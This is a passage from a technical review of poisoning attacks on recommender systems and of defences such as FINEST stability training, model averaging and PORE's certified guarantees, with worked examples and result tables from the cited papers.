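An attacker who controls a device can find out about the extra task, so Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that includes it to pass the filter. With 1% of devices malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1% with Multi-Krum and rose slightly with norm-bounding. The extra task spreads items out while the attack draws them together, so including the task largely cancels the attack.

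That result covers only one way attackers might adapt. The filter measures the average distance between items, not whether the right items are close together, so an attack that misplaced items without bunching them might pass. UA-FedRec tries something similar by moving similar articles apart and dissimilar ones together, but the UNION experiments did not include it. The filter also depends on most devices in a round being honest. If attackers were the majority, the server would discard the honest updates.

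### Where interaction perturbations end

ClusterAttack is an untargeted poisoning attack, but it does not perturb interactions. It replaces only the updates that malicious devices send, so their users' interaction records can stay unchanged.

A device that computes its update from clicks, even false ones, can only send an update that some set of clicks could produce. FedAttack stays within this limit, although it can choose new false examples in every round, which a fake user in a central log cannot do. ClusterAttack has no such limit and can push every item in the catalogue in whatever direction does the most damage. In the same tests and with the same share of malicious devices, ClusterAttack did four to six times as much harm as FedAttack.

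The 31% to 39% losses are therefore evidence about the security of federated training, not about how well a recommender withstands false clicks. A service that trains centrally computes its own updates, so an outsider would have to break into its systems to carry out ClusterAttack or UA-FedRec. Guarantees such as PORE's, which cover recommendations when an attacker adds a limited number of fake users, do not protect against arbitrary updates.

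The attack models differ in other ways too. The table includes CASPER, the one-record method, for comparison.

| Attack | Goal | Stage and means | Knowledge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Move all predicted ratings; can also promote an item | Fake ratings before central training | The entire rating matrix | A limited number of fake users |
| Fairness attack | Widen the accuracy gap between two groups | Fake users before central training | All or part of the training data, but not the model | 180 fake users to 6,040 real ones, or 60 to 587 |
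| CASPER | Reorder everyone's lists | A changed record before central training | The stored interactions and their order | One record |
| FedAttack | Lower accuracy | False examples during federated training | The current model on the attacker's devices and much of the catalogue | 1% to 5% of devices |
| UA-FedRec | Lower accuracy | False updates during federated training | The current model, the attacker's devices' data and some news titles | Mainly 1% of devices |
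| Rare-item attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Stop training from making progress | False updates during federated training | Every honest update, in the strongest version | A small share of devices |
| ClusterAttack | Make items' scores hard to tell apart | False updates during federated training | The current model and the attacker's devices' data | 0.5% to 5% of devices |

### Who would gain

A seller can expect more sales from a promotion attack that puts their product in more lists, and such an attack can require little false data. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes one in which false data made up 0.1% of a dataset of Amazon book purchases. The attack got the chosen book into about 1.1% of top-20 lists, while the closest comparable method got it into none. On a service with ten million users, 1.1% would be more than 100,000 lists.

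An untargeted attack on the same service would need 100,000 devices to reach the 1% share used in the federated experiments. Wu and colleagues also assume that those devices have normal histories, which an attacker could get by hacking real users. The attacker would also find it harder to benefit. If one of five similar services got worse, a rival behind the attack would attract perhaps a quarter of the users who left, and the other three would gain the rest without paying for the attack.

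Researchers tend to name competitors as the likely attackers. In the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues write that competitors often orchestrate untargeted attacks, but they give no example. Wu and colleagues also mention cut-throat competition, and cite a 2015 article about malicious insiders in cloud computing. Yu and colleagues warn of severe losses of customers and revenue, and cite the SGLD paper, which proposes an attack method. None of this is evidence that a company has tried to ruin a rival's recommendations.

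Attackers may have other motives. Wang and Ge suggest that a rival might want to damage a platform's reputation for fairness or get its owner into legal trouble, which could succeed even if few users noticed worse recommendations. An extortionist could profit directly by threatening to degrade a service unless its owner paid. Someone with a grudge might attack without expecting any benefit.

An attacker may also have to keep paying after the first attack. Wang and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure the immediate effect, whereas a live service keeps adding real data and updating its model, which may dilute the poisoned data. A seller might make enough money from a few good weeks, but a rival who wanted users to leave would probably have to keep the recommendations bad for longer, and so keep paying for accounts and risking discovery.

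### Whether the operator would notice

Attackers who promote items have a reason to keep recommendations accurate. *Spattack* describes an attack that promotes items only to a chosen group, such as health supplements to older people, and is meant to leave everyone else's recommendations unchanged, partly to avoid detection. *VENOMREC* also reports comparable accuracy after its attack.

An attacker whose goal is lower accuracy can't hide in this way. Even the 5% loss that FedAttack causes with MF would be easy to see on a large service. In a test with a million users, the number of correct top-five predictions would fall from about 35,500 to 33,600, while random variation would usually be only about 200. On the 6,040 MovieLens users, the same loss is about 12 correct predictions, which is within random variation. Small services are therefore less able to detect a modest attack, although even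 they could easily detect a 31% loss.

An operator who notices a fall in accuracy still has to find the cause, which could be an attack, a software error, a holiday or a change in the catalogue. In federated training, the operator can't look through users' histories for false records. But the operator can limit the damage by returning to an earlier version of the model during the search.

An attack that reordered everyone's lists without lowering accuracy would be much harder to detect. Accuracy monitoring would miss it, and comparing the lists directly might not reveal it either, because ordinary retraining can also change them a great deal. But a competitor may gain less from such an attack, since there is little evidence that users leave a service when equally good recommendations replace the old ones.

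The experiments with these untargeted attacks on federated recommenders report accuracy, not the similarity of rank lists before and after the attack. They therefore don't show how many users received different recommendations, or whether attacks too weak to lower accuracy still reordered the lists. Researchers could check this by calculating Jaccard@10 between the clean and attacked models they have already trained, and comparing it with Jaccard@10 between two models trained on clean data with different seeds.

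Operators can use the same comparison to check updates. If lists change far more after an update than when only the seed changes, the new data is worth inspecting, though the cause could be a popular new release rather than an attack. Measuring accuracy separately for different groups of users would help detect the fairness attack, which may not show up at all as a drop in the overall average and even raised it for NCF on MovieLens.

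## Training models to keep their lists stable

Comparing lists after each update can reveal changes in recommendations but does not prevent them. The main method for preventing them is FINEST (Oh et al., 2024), which trains a recommender to reproduce a reference list for each history while still predicting the next item.

### Why ordinary robust training is not enough

The survey by Zhang and colleagues counts adversarial training among the main defences against malicious data. This method adds small disturbances during training, usually chosen to raise the training loss, so that the model learns to work despite them. But cross-entropy loss stays the same when two wrong items swap scores, so choosing disturbances that raise it does not favour those that merely reorder wrong items. The model is therefore not trained to resist such reordering, and may learn to keep the true next song in third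 place while the rest of the list changes.

Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018), in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*, applied adversarial training to an autoencoder, a network that compresses the record of a user's choices and then reconstructs it, which also produces scores for items the user has not tried. Random noise in the weights that produce the item scores barely mattered. On MovieLens-1M, the share of test items in the top five went from 0.5708 to 0.5694. Noise chosen to raise the loss cut it to 0.32. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise and $\epsilon$ is the permitted size, this harmful noise is approximately

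$$\mathbf{n}_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

The ACAE method first trains an autoencoder normally. It then alternates between finding harmful noise and adjusting the weights to lower the loss both with and without that noise. Both losses measure how well the model reproduces users' actual choices.

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, object that noise in a model's weights does not resemble poisoning, where an attacker adds accounts. Their method, APT (adversarial poisoning training), adds fake users whose interactions are chosen to lower the model's average training loss. In tests against five poisoning attacks on four datasets, APT made recommenders more robust than the alternatives did. Both this paper and *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), a later work on adversarial training, address attacks that change how often chosen items appear,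 which is a different goal from keeping every user's whole list stable.

### How FINEST works

FINEST starts from a recommender that engineers have already trained, which Oh and colleagues call the base model.

1. The base model ranks the items for every training example, and FINEST keeps the top of each ranking as a reference list.
2. FINEST picks 1% of the interactions at random. It deletes each one, replaces its item or inserts another item before it, with equal probability. The new item is always the least popular one in the data.
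3. It computes the usual next-item loss on this perturbed data.
4. For the examples it left alone, it adds a penalty if the model's current scores depart from the reference list.
5. It updates the model and returns to step 2 with a fresh random selection, for 50 passes in all.

Over 50 passes, FINEST perturbs about 40% of the interactions at least once, so the model should depend less on any particular record.

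Let $i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_{2K}$ be the first $2K$ items of a reference list, and let $s(i)$ be the current model's score for item $i$. The penalty for one example is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max\bigl(s(i_{k+1}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_1,\, 0\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(s(i_{k+K}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_2,\, 0\bigr)$$

The first sum protects the order within the top K by requiring each item to score at least $\lambda_1$ more than the next. The second is meant to keep the next K items below the top K by requiring each top-K item to score at least $\lambda_2$ more than the item K places further down. Both margins were 0.1 in the experiments. The total loss is the next-item loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these penalties, with $\lambda = 1$.

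Suppose K is 2 and the reference order is a, b, c, d. During fine-tuning, the model gives these items scores of 2.00, 2.30, 2.25 and 1.00, so the order becomes b, c, a, d and item a drops out of the top two.

| Required order | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 2.30 − 2.00 + 0.10 | 0.40 |
| a above c | 2.25 − 2.00 + 0.10 | 0.35 |
| b above d | 1.00 − 2.30 + 0.10 = −1.20 | 0.00 |
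| Total | | 0.75 |

Training lowers the penalty by raising a's score and lowering those of b and c. If the scores become 2.40, 2.10, 2.05 and 1.00, the penalty is zero and the reference order is restored.

But the formula never compares b with c. Scores of 3.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0 also give a penalty of zero, although the top two are now a and c. The experiments used the top 200 items of each reference list, so K was probably 100. Item 101 could then rise to second place, item 102 to fourth and so on without any penalty, and only five of the original top ten would remain there. The formula also leaves out items below 200th place. The next-item loss makes such extreme cases unlikely, but a penalty of zero does not guarantee that the user sees a stable list. Requiring the Kth item to score above each of the next K would fix most of this problem.

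The margins also separate nearly tied items, which are the most likely to swap after retraining. But with K at 100, the penalty reaches zero only if the first item scores at least 9.9 more than the hundredth. In a model trained with cross-entropy, a gap of 9.9 makes the first item about 20,000 times as probable as the hundredth. If a listener would be equally happy with any of the hundred songs, training has to compromise between accurate probabilities and an order that doesn't reflect the listener's preferences.

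### Results

Oh and colleagues compared FINEST with the untreated TiSASRec, BERT4Rec and LSTM models on the LastFM, Foursquare and Reddit data, again perturbing 0.1% of the training interactions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models with APT, with ACAE, and on randomly perturbed data without reference lists. The figures below are Jaccard@10 after random deletions on the two largest datasets.

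| Dataset | Model | Untreated | Random perturbations | APT | ACAE | FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.295 | 0.297 | 0.294 | 0.659 |
| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.352 | 0.482 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.590 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.651 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.508 |
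| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.412 |

With FINEST, TiSASRec's lists on LastFM kept about 7.9 of their ten items instead of 4.3. BERT4Rec improved less, from about 4.8 items to 6.5. The weakest result was for the LSTM on Foursquare after CASPER deletions, where the number of items kept rose from about two to 3.6, so most of the list still changed.

APT and ACAE improved stability only a little, and in most cases slightly less than training on random perturbations did. This fits the argument about wrong items, but it is a poor test of the original methods because Oh and colleagues changed both. APT works only with matrix factorization, so they replaced its helpful fake users with profiles from an attack method that promotes chosen items. They moved ACAE's noise from the model's weights to the embeddings of the input items.

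FINEST did not reduce accuracy. On unperturbed LastFM data, MRR rose from 0.154 to 0.164 for TiSASRec, from 0.158 to 0.168 for BERT4Rec and from 0.156 to 0.169 for the LSTM. MRR also rose for all three models on Foursquare, although only BERT4Rec's gain there was statistically significant.

Oh and colleagues removed the parts of FINEST one at a time to find out which ones matter, using BERT4Rec on LastFM with CASPER deletions.

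| Version | RBO | Jaccard@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.754 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| FINEST without simulated perturbations | 0.812 | 0.435 | 0.163 |
| FINEST without the reference penalty | 0.773 | 0.366 | 0.167 |
| FINEST without the top-K order term | 0.827 | 0.466 | 0.166 |
| FINEST without the next-K term | 0.796 | 0.425 | 0.171 |
| Full FINEST | 0.832 | 0.476 | 0.168 |

The reference penalty accounts for most of the stability but little of the accuracy gain, since MRR rose almost as much without it. Oh and colleagues attribute that gain to the simulated perturbations, which act as extra training data. Some of it may come from longer training, because the untreated model did not get 50 more passes over unaltered data.

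The full method also made recommendation stability more equal across users. The relative gap in stability between users with the most and least accurate recommendations shrank from 143% to 62%.

### Deletions and replacements

The main results are for deletions, and the results for replacements are very different. The RBO scores below are for BERT4Rec on LastFM and come from the 2023 workshop paper by Oh and colleagues. "Early" and "late" mean the first and last 10% of users' interactions.

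| Records chosen | Deletion, untreated | Deletion, FINEST | Insertion, untreated | Insertion, FINEST | Replacement, untreated | Replacement, FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Early | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Late | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CASPER | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Oh and colleagues explain that replacing an item has less effect on how the program builds its training sequences than deleting or inserting one. A related explanation is that deletions and insertions change the number of records, so the same seed may shuffle the data or hide items differently throughout training. The effect would then resemble that of a new seed, and the choice of records would hardly matter. Consistent with this, the untreated scores for deletion and insertion are nearly identical, however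 the records are chosen.

The choice of record did matter for replacements, which keep the number of records the same. Replacements also left less for FINEST to repair, and its gain was only 0.03 when they were random. FINEST may therefore counteract changes in how training proceeds more than it protects against false data. A live service could still benefit, since the number of records changes every time it retrains.

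### Which model supplied the reference lists

The stability score compares a model trained on the original data with one trained on perturbed data. FINEST fine-tunes a model to match reference lists, so the meaning of a high score depends on where the second model's reference lists came from.

If the reference lists came from a base model trained on the perturbed data, then each run had its own references, and a high score would mean that FINEST makes separately trained models produce similar lists. If they came from the model trained on the original data, then both runs had the same references. The second model would have been trained with the lists it was later supposed to match, so some agreement would follow from the design.

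The 2024 paper leaves open whether the models trained on original and perturbed data share reference lists. Oh and colleagues state their goal as fine-tuning the perturbed-data model until its lists are identical to those of the original-data model, which suggests shared references. They also write that any sufficiently accurate pre-trained model can supply the lists. But their algorithm uses one base model both as the source of the lists and as the starting point for fine-tuning. Applying the algorithm separately to each run would produce separate reference lists.

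The results are easier to explain if the models shared references. Before fine-tuning, the two BERT4Rec models in the ablation test agreed on about 4.8 items out of ten. Fine-tuning with the penalty but no simulated perturbations raised the overlap to about 6.1. With separate references, the penalty would have preserved most of the disagreement by holding each model close to its own list. Extra training alone might bring the models somewhat closer, but probably not by that much.

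The two runs probably started fine-tuning from different trained weights. Sharing the same weights would have made agreement even easier, but it should have helped the comparison methods too, and fine-tuning on random perturbations raised TiSASRec's Jaccard@10 on LastFM only from 0.275 to 0.295.

Even with shared references, agreement would not be automatic, because the test histories extend into the last 10% of each user's interactions. FINEST had no reference lists for those interactions, so the model had to carry the learned order over to new histories. Agreement would show that one model can imitate another, but not that training has become less sensitive to its data. APT and ACAE would also have been at a disadvantage because they had no lists to imitate. An operator who only wants agreement with the original model can keep using that model, which would score a perfect 1.

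Running FINEST with both kinds of reference would answer the question. A harder test would give the original model's lists to a model trained on only half of the data. If the two models' lists still agreed closely, the agreement would come from copying. Oh's list of papers, *Publications (Google Scholar Profile)*, links to the FINEST code, which can be checked to see whether the perturbed run loads lists saved from the original run.

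Reproducing the figures may take some care. During peer review of the journal version, one referee ran the code on two machines and got results that led to different conclusions. A referee in the next round considered the problem solved. By then the researchers had replaced the LSTM with LRURec, a recommender from 2024.

### Stability around an arbitrary list

Using last week's model as the reference is reasonable on a live service if the aim is to spare users unnecessary changes. But last week's lists are partly accidental, and FINEST would preserve whichever lists came first, so a user who started with poor recommendations is more likely to keep getting them.

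FINEST can adapt more easily to a change in one listener's tastes than to a change in listeners' general habits. If a jazz listener turns to opera, the old model can produce a reference list for the new history, and that list may already contain opera, in which case the penalty doesn't hinder the change. The penalty does hinder adaptation when listeners in general begin to follow one song with another that the old model ranked low, because the reference lists still reflect the earlier habit. Only the next-item loss then favors the new pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to that loss. Oh and colleagues found that a large $\lambda$ can make next-item predictions less accurate.

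New releases are partly exempt from the penalty. A song that did not exist when the reference model was trained is in no reference list, so the penalty does not keep its rank low. The penalty does make it harder for an old song in 150th place to move up when it suddenly becomes popular.

The experiments used fixed datasets and did not measure how quickly a stabilized model learns new patterns, which is the plasticity part of the stability–plasticity trade-off. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) offers some indirect evidence by comparing matrix factorization with a recurrent network, which reads a history one item at a time. Matrix factorization gave users more power to change their own recommendations, but other users' behaviour also affected those recommendations more. The two models are very different, so the comparison can't show that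 making a given model more stable would give its users less control.

### Distillation and averaging

Distillation trains a new model partly to reproduce an older model's outputs. FINEST is a form of distillation that copies the order of items, whereas the usual form copies their probabilities. Suppose the old model gives two songs probabilities of 2.1% and 2.0%. Ordinary distillation pulls the new model toward those values, leaving the songs nearly tied. FINEST's margin of 0.1 requires the first song to be at least 10.5% more probable than the second. FINEST should therefore keep their order more reliably, but ordinary distillation better preserves the near tie, which indicates that the order matters little.

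Oh and colleagues mention distillation and careful retraining as known ways to reduce predictive churn. They rejected some ranking-distillation methods because these may reduce next-item accuracy. Their comparison did not include distillation from the previous model, continued training from its weights, or averaging.

Averaging the predictions of several models trained with different seeds needs no reference list. Some of the variation between training runs then cancels out. Suppose one item scores $g$ more than another on average, and this gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, following a normal distribution. If a service averages $M$ independent models, the chance that the average puts the two items in the wrong order is

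$$q = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two such averages, trained separately, disagree about the order with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| Average gap between the items | One model | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 43% | 27% | 4% |
| One standard deviation | 27% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

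Averaging can thus make an order more stable if training tends to favour it, but not if training favours neither order. In that case, FINEST can still keep the list stable by preserving whichever order came first. The calculation also leaves out any effect that a changed record has on all the models alike, which averaging does not cancel.

Averaging is simpler than FINEST but does not take less computation. Four models take four times as much training, and four times as much computation for each recommendation unless engineers distil them into one model. FINEST adds 50 passes to an original training run of up to 100, plus the work of producing the reference lists. On the Steam data, with 7.8 million interactions, FINEST took 9.7 hours.

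Experiments on language-model recommenders suggest that combining rankings may not stabilize the part of the list that users see. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) measures how much a ranking changes when the same candidate items appear in a different order in the model's input. Among other methods, it tests bootstrapping, which ranks the candidates several times in shuffled order and merges the results. For a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model on film data, bootstrapping raised the rank correlation between orderings from 0.536 to 0.689, but agreement on the top five fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.660. Shuffling candidates is different from retraining with a new seed, so averaging separately trained recommenders might work better.

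Another option is to return a set of items that can include near-ties instead of choosing between them. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes methods that do this with a proof of stability. If the tenth and eleventh items have almost the same score, the set can include both, so a tiny change in the data no longer determines which one is dropped. However, the set may contain more items than the page can show. Voting among many models can also provide a proven guarantee, though of a different kind.

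### Work since FINEST

No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been tested as FINEST was, by checking whether whole rank lists stay stable after retraining on perturbed data. Recent work on stable recommendations is more often about re-rankers, which put a short list of candidates into a final order. *Towards Principled Learning for Re-ranking in Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes that running a re-ranker on its own output should change nothing, and that the same candidates should end up in the same order regardless of their initial order.

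*One Pass, Any Order* introduces InvariRank, which produced almost identical rankings regardless of the candidates' starting order, with competitive accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on whole lists was the most accurate approach in the same tests, but its rankings still depended on the starting order.

Other re-rankers are still far from stable. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) tested two methods, Jev and Decisions, on film and television data, using three arrangements of the same candidates for each user. With 20 candidates, changing the arrangement moved the true item into or out of the top ten in 27% of comparisons for Jev and 35% for Decisions. With 200 candidates, the rates were 5% and 8%, mainly because the true item rarely reached the top ten. Among users whose true item reached the top ten at least once, NDCG@10 was the same for all three arrangements in 20% of cases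 with Jev and 6% with Decisions.

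## Proven limits on how far recommendations can change

FINEST made lists more stable under the perturbations its developers tried, but those tests do not show how lists would change under others. Tests of defences against attacks have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the rare-item attack on federated recommenders, tested a server that combines updates by taking their median. On MovieLens-100k, the hit rate for the top five recommendations (HR@5) fell by 12% when 5% of devices were malicious and by 88% when 10% were. If the test had stopped at 5%, the defence would have seemed fairly safe. A proof, by contrast, covers every attack within stated limits, including those not yet invented.

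Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, gave the first such proof for fake users. They call a recommender $(e, r)$-provably robust for a user if at least $r$ items from a chosen set stay in that user's recommendations whatever an attacker does with at most $e$ fake users:

$$\min_{M' \in \mathcal{L}(M, e)} |I_u \cap \mathcal{A}(M', u)| \ge r$$

Here $M$ is the original table of ratings, and $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ is the set of tables an attacker could produce by adding up to $e$ fake users. $\mathcal{A}(M',u)$ is the list user $u$ gets when the system uses the altered table $M'$, $I_u$ is the chosen set of items, and $r$ is the certified intersection size. The attacker may know all the data and the whole model, and each fake user may rate every item.

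If $I_u$ holds the ten items the user would get without an attack, the proof limits how much the list can change. With $r = 6$, for example, Jaccard@10 is guaranteed to be at least 6/14, or about 0.43. If $I_u$ instead holds the test items the user actually chose, the proof limits the loss of accuracy.

### Voting among models trained on subsets of users

PORE wraps around an existing recommendation algorithm.

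1. Draw a random subset of $s$ users.
2. Train a base recommender on their ratings alone.
3. Let it recommend $N'$ items to each user in the subset and none to anyone else.
4. Repeat with many subsets, and give each user the $N$ items that received the most votes.

If fake users are few and the subsets are small, most subsets contain no fake users, and an attacker cannot influence the models trained on those subsets. In the slides for their conference talk, Jia and colleagues give an example with four real users, one fake user and five items. When a single model is trained on all five users, the third user's recommendation changes from item 1 to item 2. With subsets of two users, item 1 gets two votes from clean subsets and item 2 gets one from a subset with the fake user, so the third user is still recommended item 1.

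According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of robust recommenders, another common way to prove such limits, adding random noise to a model's input, is hard to use here because the inputs are discrete and have meanings. A film's identity, for example, cannot be altered slightly. PORE avoids this problem by randomly leaving out users instead.

### How many votes fake users can add

Let $p_i$ be the share of all possible subsets whose base recommender suggests item $i$ to a given user. With $n$ real users, each user belongs to a fraction $s/n$ of the subsets, so no $p_i$ can exceed $s/n$.

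The proof assumes the worst about every subset that contains a fake user, namely that the attacker dictates its votes. The term $\sigma$ measures how many such votes a user could receive:

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

The first part is the number of subsets that include the user after the attack, and the second is the number before it, both relative to the original number of subsets. Their difference is therefore the number of new subsets that contain both the user and at least one fake user, relative to that same original number.

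For 1,000 real users and subsets of 100, $\sigma$ is about 0.011 with one fake user and 0.068 with five. Since $s/n$ is 0.1, five fake users can add about two-thirds as many votes as the most popular item could have had. The table shows how this depends on $s$.

| Users per subset | Highest possible $p_i$ | $\sigma$, one fake user | $\sigma$, five fake users | $\sigma$ for five, relative to highest $p_i$ |
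|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 68% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.128 | 1.465 | 488% |

Small subsets are less likely to include fake users, but a model trained on ten people has little data for predicting anyone's taste. Each user also gets few votes. With subsets of ten, only about 1,000 of 100,000 base recommenders would include a given user, so estimates of $p_i$ would be less precise. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger subsets gave stronger guarantees when there were very few fake users, but the guarantees weakened faster as the number of fake users grew.

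### Finding the number of items that survive

To leave fewer than $r$ items of the chosen set in a list of $N$, an attacker must get at least $N - r + 1$ outside items into it, each with at least as many votes as the set's $r$th strongest item. The theorem says that $r$ items are safe if the available votes cannot achieve this. When each base recommender suggests one item, which is the default, the condition is

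$$p_{(r)} > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1} \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_c + \sigma}{c}$$

where $p_{(r)}$ is the $r$th highest probability in the chosen set, and $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots$ are the probabilities of the $N-r+1$ strongest outside items, weakest first. PORE tries different values of $r$ and keeps the largest that meets the condition.

Suppose a user gets three recommendations, a, b and c, with probabilities of 0.040, 0.025 and 0.015. The strongest alternatives are x, y and z, at 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. As before, there are 1,000 real users and subsets of 100.

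| Fake users | Items to keep | What the attacker needs | Most votes those items can each reach | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | x level with c (0.015) | 0.008 + 0.011 = 0.019 | No |
| 1 | 2 | x and y level with b (0.025) | (0.014 + 0.011)/2 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | x and y level with b (0.025) | (0.014 + 0.068)/2 = 0.041 | No |
| 5 | 1 | x, y and z level with a (0.040) | (0.018 + 0.068)/3 = 0.029 | Yes |

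The certified intersection size is two with one fake user and falls to one with five fake users. The result in the last row depends on considering several items jointly. Taken alone, z could reach 0.072, well above a. But each new subset has only one vote for this user, so a vote for z cannot also count for x or y.

The joint bound also limits any possible guarantee. With ten recommendations, the attacker has to lift ten outside items to remove the last item of the set, so $\sigma$ must stay below $10s/n$. This gives the following limits for the subset sizes in the experiments, even if every base recommender agreed on the same item.

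| Dataset | Real users | Users per subset | Most fake users with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 200 | 10 |
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 300 | 6 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 27 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1,000 | 13 |

Wang and Ge's fairness attack on MovieLens-1M used 180 fake users. Any guarantee against that many would require training each base recommender on about 80 users or fewer.

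### Certified accuracy on film ratings

Certified precision is the share of a user's recommendations that are guaranteed to be test items, and certified recall is the share of the user's test items that are guaranteed to be recommended. Both are averaged over real users. Jia and colleagues show their certified results as curves, but *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for PORE on MovieLens-100k next to those for its own method. Each recommendation list has ten items, and the base recommender suggests films similar to those a user has rated.

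| Fake users | Precision, PORE | Precision, Lai and colleagues | Recall, PORE | Recall, Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Without an attack, PORE's lists contain about two correct films out of ten. With three fake users, PORE guarantees an average of just over half a correct film per list. With ten fake users, the average falls to 0.15, so at least 85% of users have no guarantee. These are lower limits, and a real attack might do far less damage, because a fake user in a subset rarely controls every vote of the model trained on that subset.

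Lai and colleagues get higher figures partly by assuming a weaker attacker. Their method randomly drops whole users and individual ratings, and their proof allows each fake user at most ten ratings. If the method drops each user with probability $p_n$ and each remaining rating with probability $p_e$, the chance that it removes everything from $\rho$ fake users with $\tau$ ratings each is

$$\hat{p} = \left(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\right)^{\rho}$$

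With $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, this is 39% for ten fake users with ten ratings each, compared with 35% from dropping users alone. But the average real user in this dataset has 106 ratings, so the guarantee does not cover a fake user with a typical number of ratings.

Voting reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues compared single models with voting for two algorithms, item-based recommendation (IR) and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to score items a user chose higher than items they did not. The figures are Precision@10.

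| Dataset | Algorithm | Single model | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | IR | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M | IR | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These tests used 300 and 1,000 users per subset, while most of the certified results used 200 and 500. The comparison therefore somewhat favors PORE, though Jia and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack was similar across the subset sizes they tried.

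Jia and colleagues also adapted plain bagging, an earlier voting method with a robustness proof for classifiers. On MovieLens-10M, its certified precision and recall fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE still gave a guarantee. They attribute the difference to PORE's joint treatment of items. Another likely reason is that a proof designed for classifiers has to allow for a hostile vote from every new subset, including those that leave out the user receiving the recommendations. With 1,000 real users and subsets of 100, one fake user creates new subsets equal to 0.111 of the original number. That is more than the largest share of votes any item can get, which is 0.1 because only a tenth of the original subsets include the user.

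### The price of a proof

PORE trains 100,000 base recommenders by default. On MovieLens-1M, each is trained on 500 of the 6,040 users, so training them all processes about 8,300 times as much data as one ordinary run. If an ordinary run took 1.5 hours, the average in Betello and colleagues' experiments with sequential models, and training time were proportional to the data, PORE would need about 12,400 machine-hours, though the models can be trained in parallel. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 base recommenders, each trained on 5,000 users.

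Training a model on every possible subset is infeasible, so PORE estimates each item's probability from a sample of models and uses a cautious lower or upper limit. Training more models brings these limits closer together, and a service needs far more models to prove a strong guarantee than to make good recommendations. The probability that the calculation gives any user a wrong $r$ is at most 0.1%. However, the theorem applies to the vote across all possible subsets, so a service that counts only a sample of the votes may get a different result when two items are nearly tied.

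The calculation also assumes that the existing ratings are clean. If the ratings table already contains fake users, the calculation bounds only the effect of adding more.

### Changes and models outside the guarantee

PORE's proof covers added users, and the limit for a given number of them is the same whether they are honest or malicious. The proof does not cover edits to existing users' records, such as the single deletions and replacements that reordered everyone's lists in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

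The same reasoning could extend to such edits, because changing one person's record affects only the subsets that contain that person. With 1,000 users and subsets of 100, just under 1% of subsets contain both that person and any given other user, so no item probability for the other user could move by more than 0.0099. Two items whose probabilities differ by more than 0.0198 could not swap places. This limit would not protect the person whose record changed, because every subset used to produce their recommendations contains the edited record.

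The theorem applies to any base algorithm, but IR and BPR are not deep sequential models. A sequential recommender can recommend items to any user with a history, including users outside its training data. To keep PORE's guarantee, it would have to make no recommendations for users outside its training subset. Otherwise, the attacker would gain votes that $\sigma$ does not count. Deep models' recommendations may also vary more from subset to subset, which would spread their votes over more items and lower $r$.

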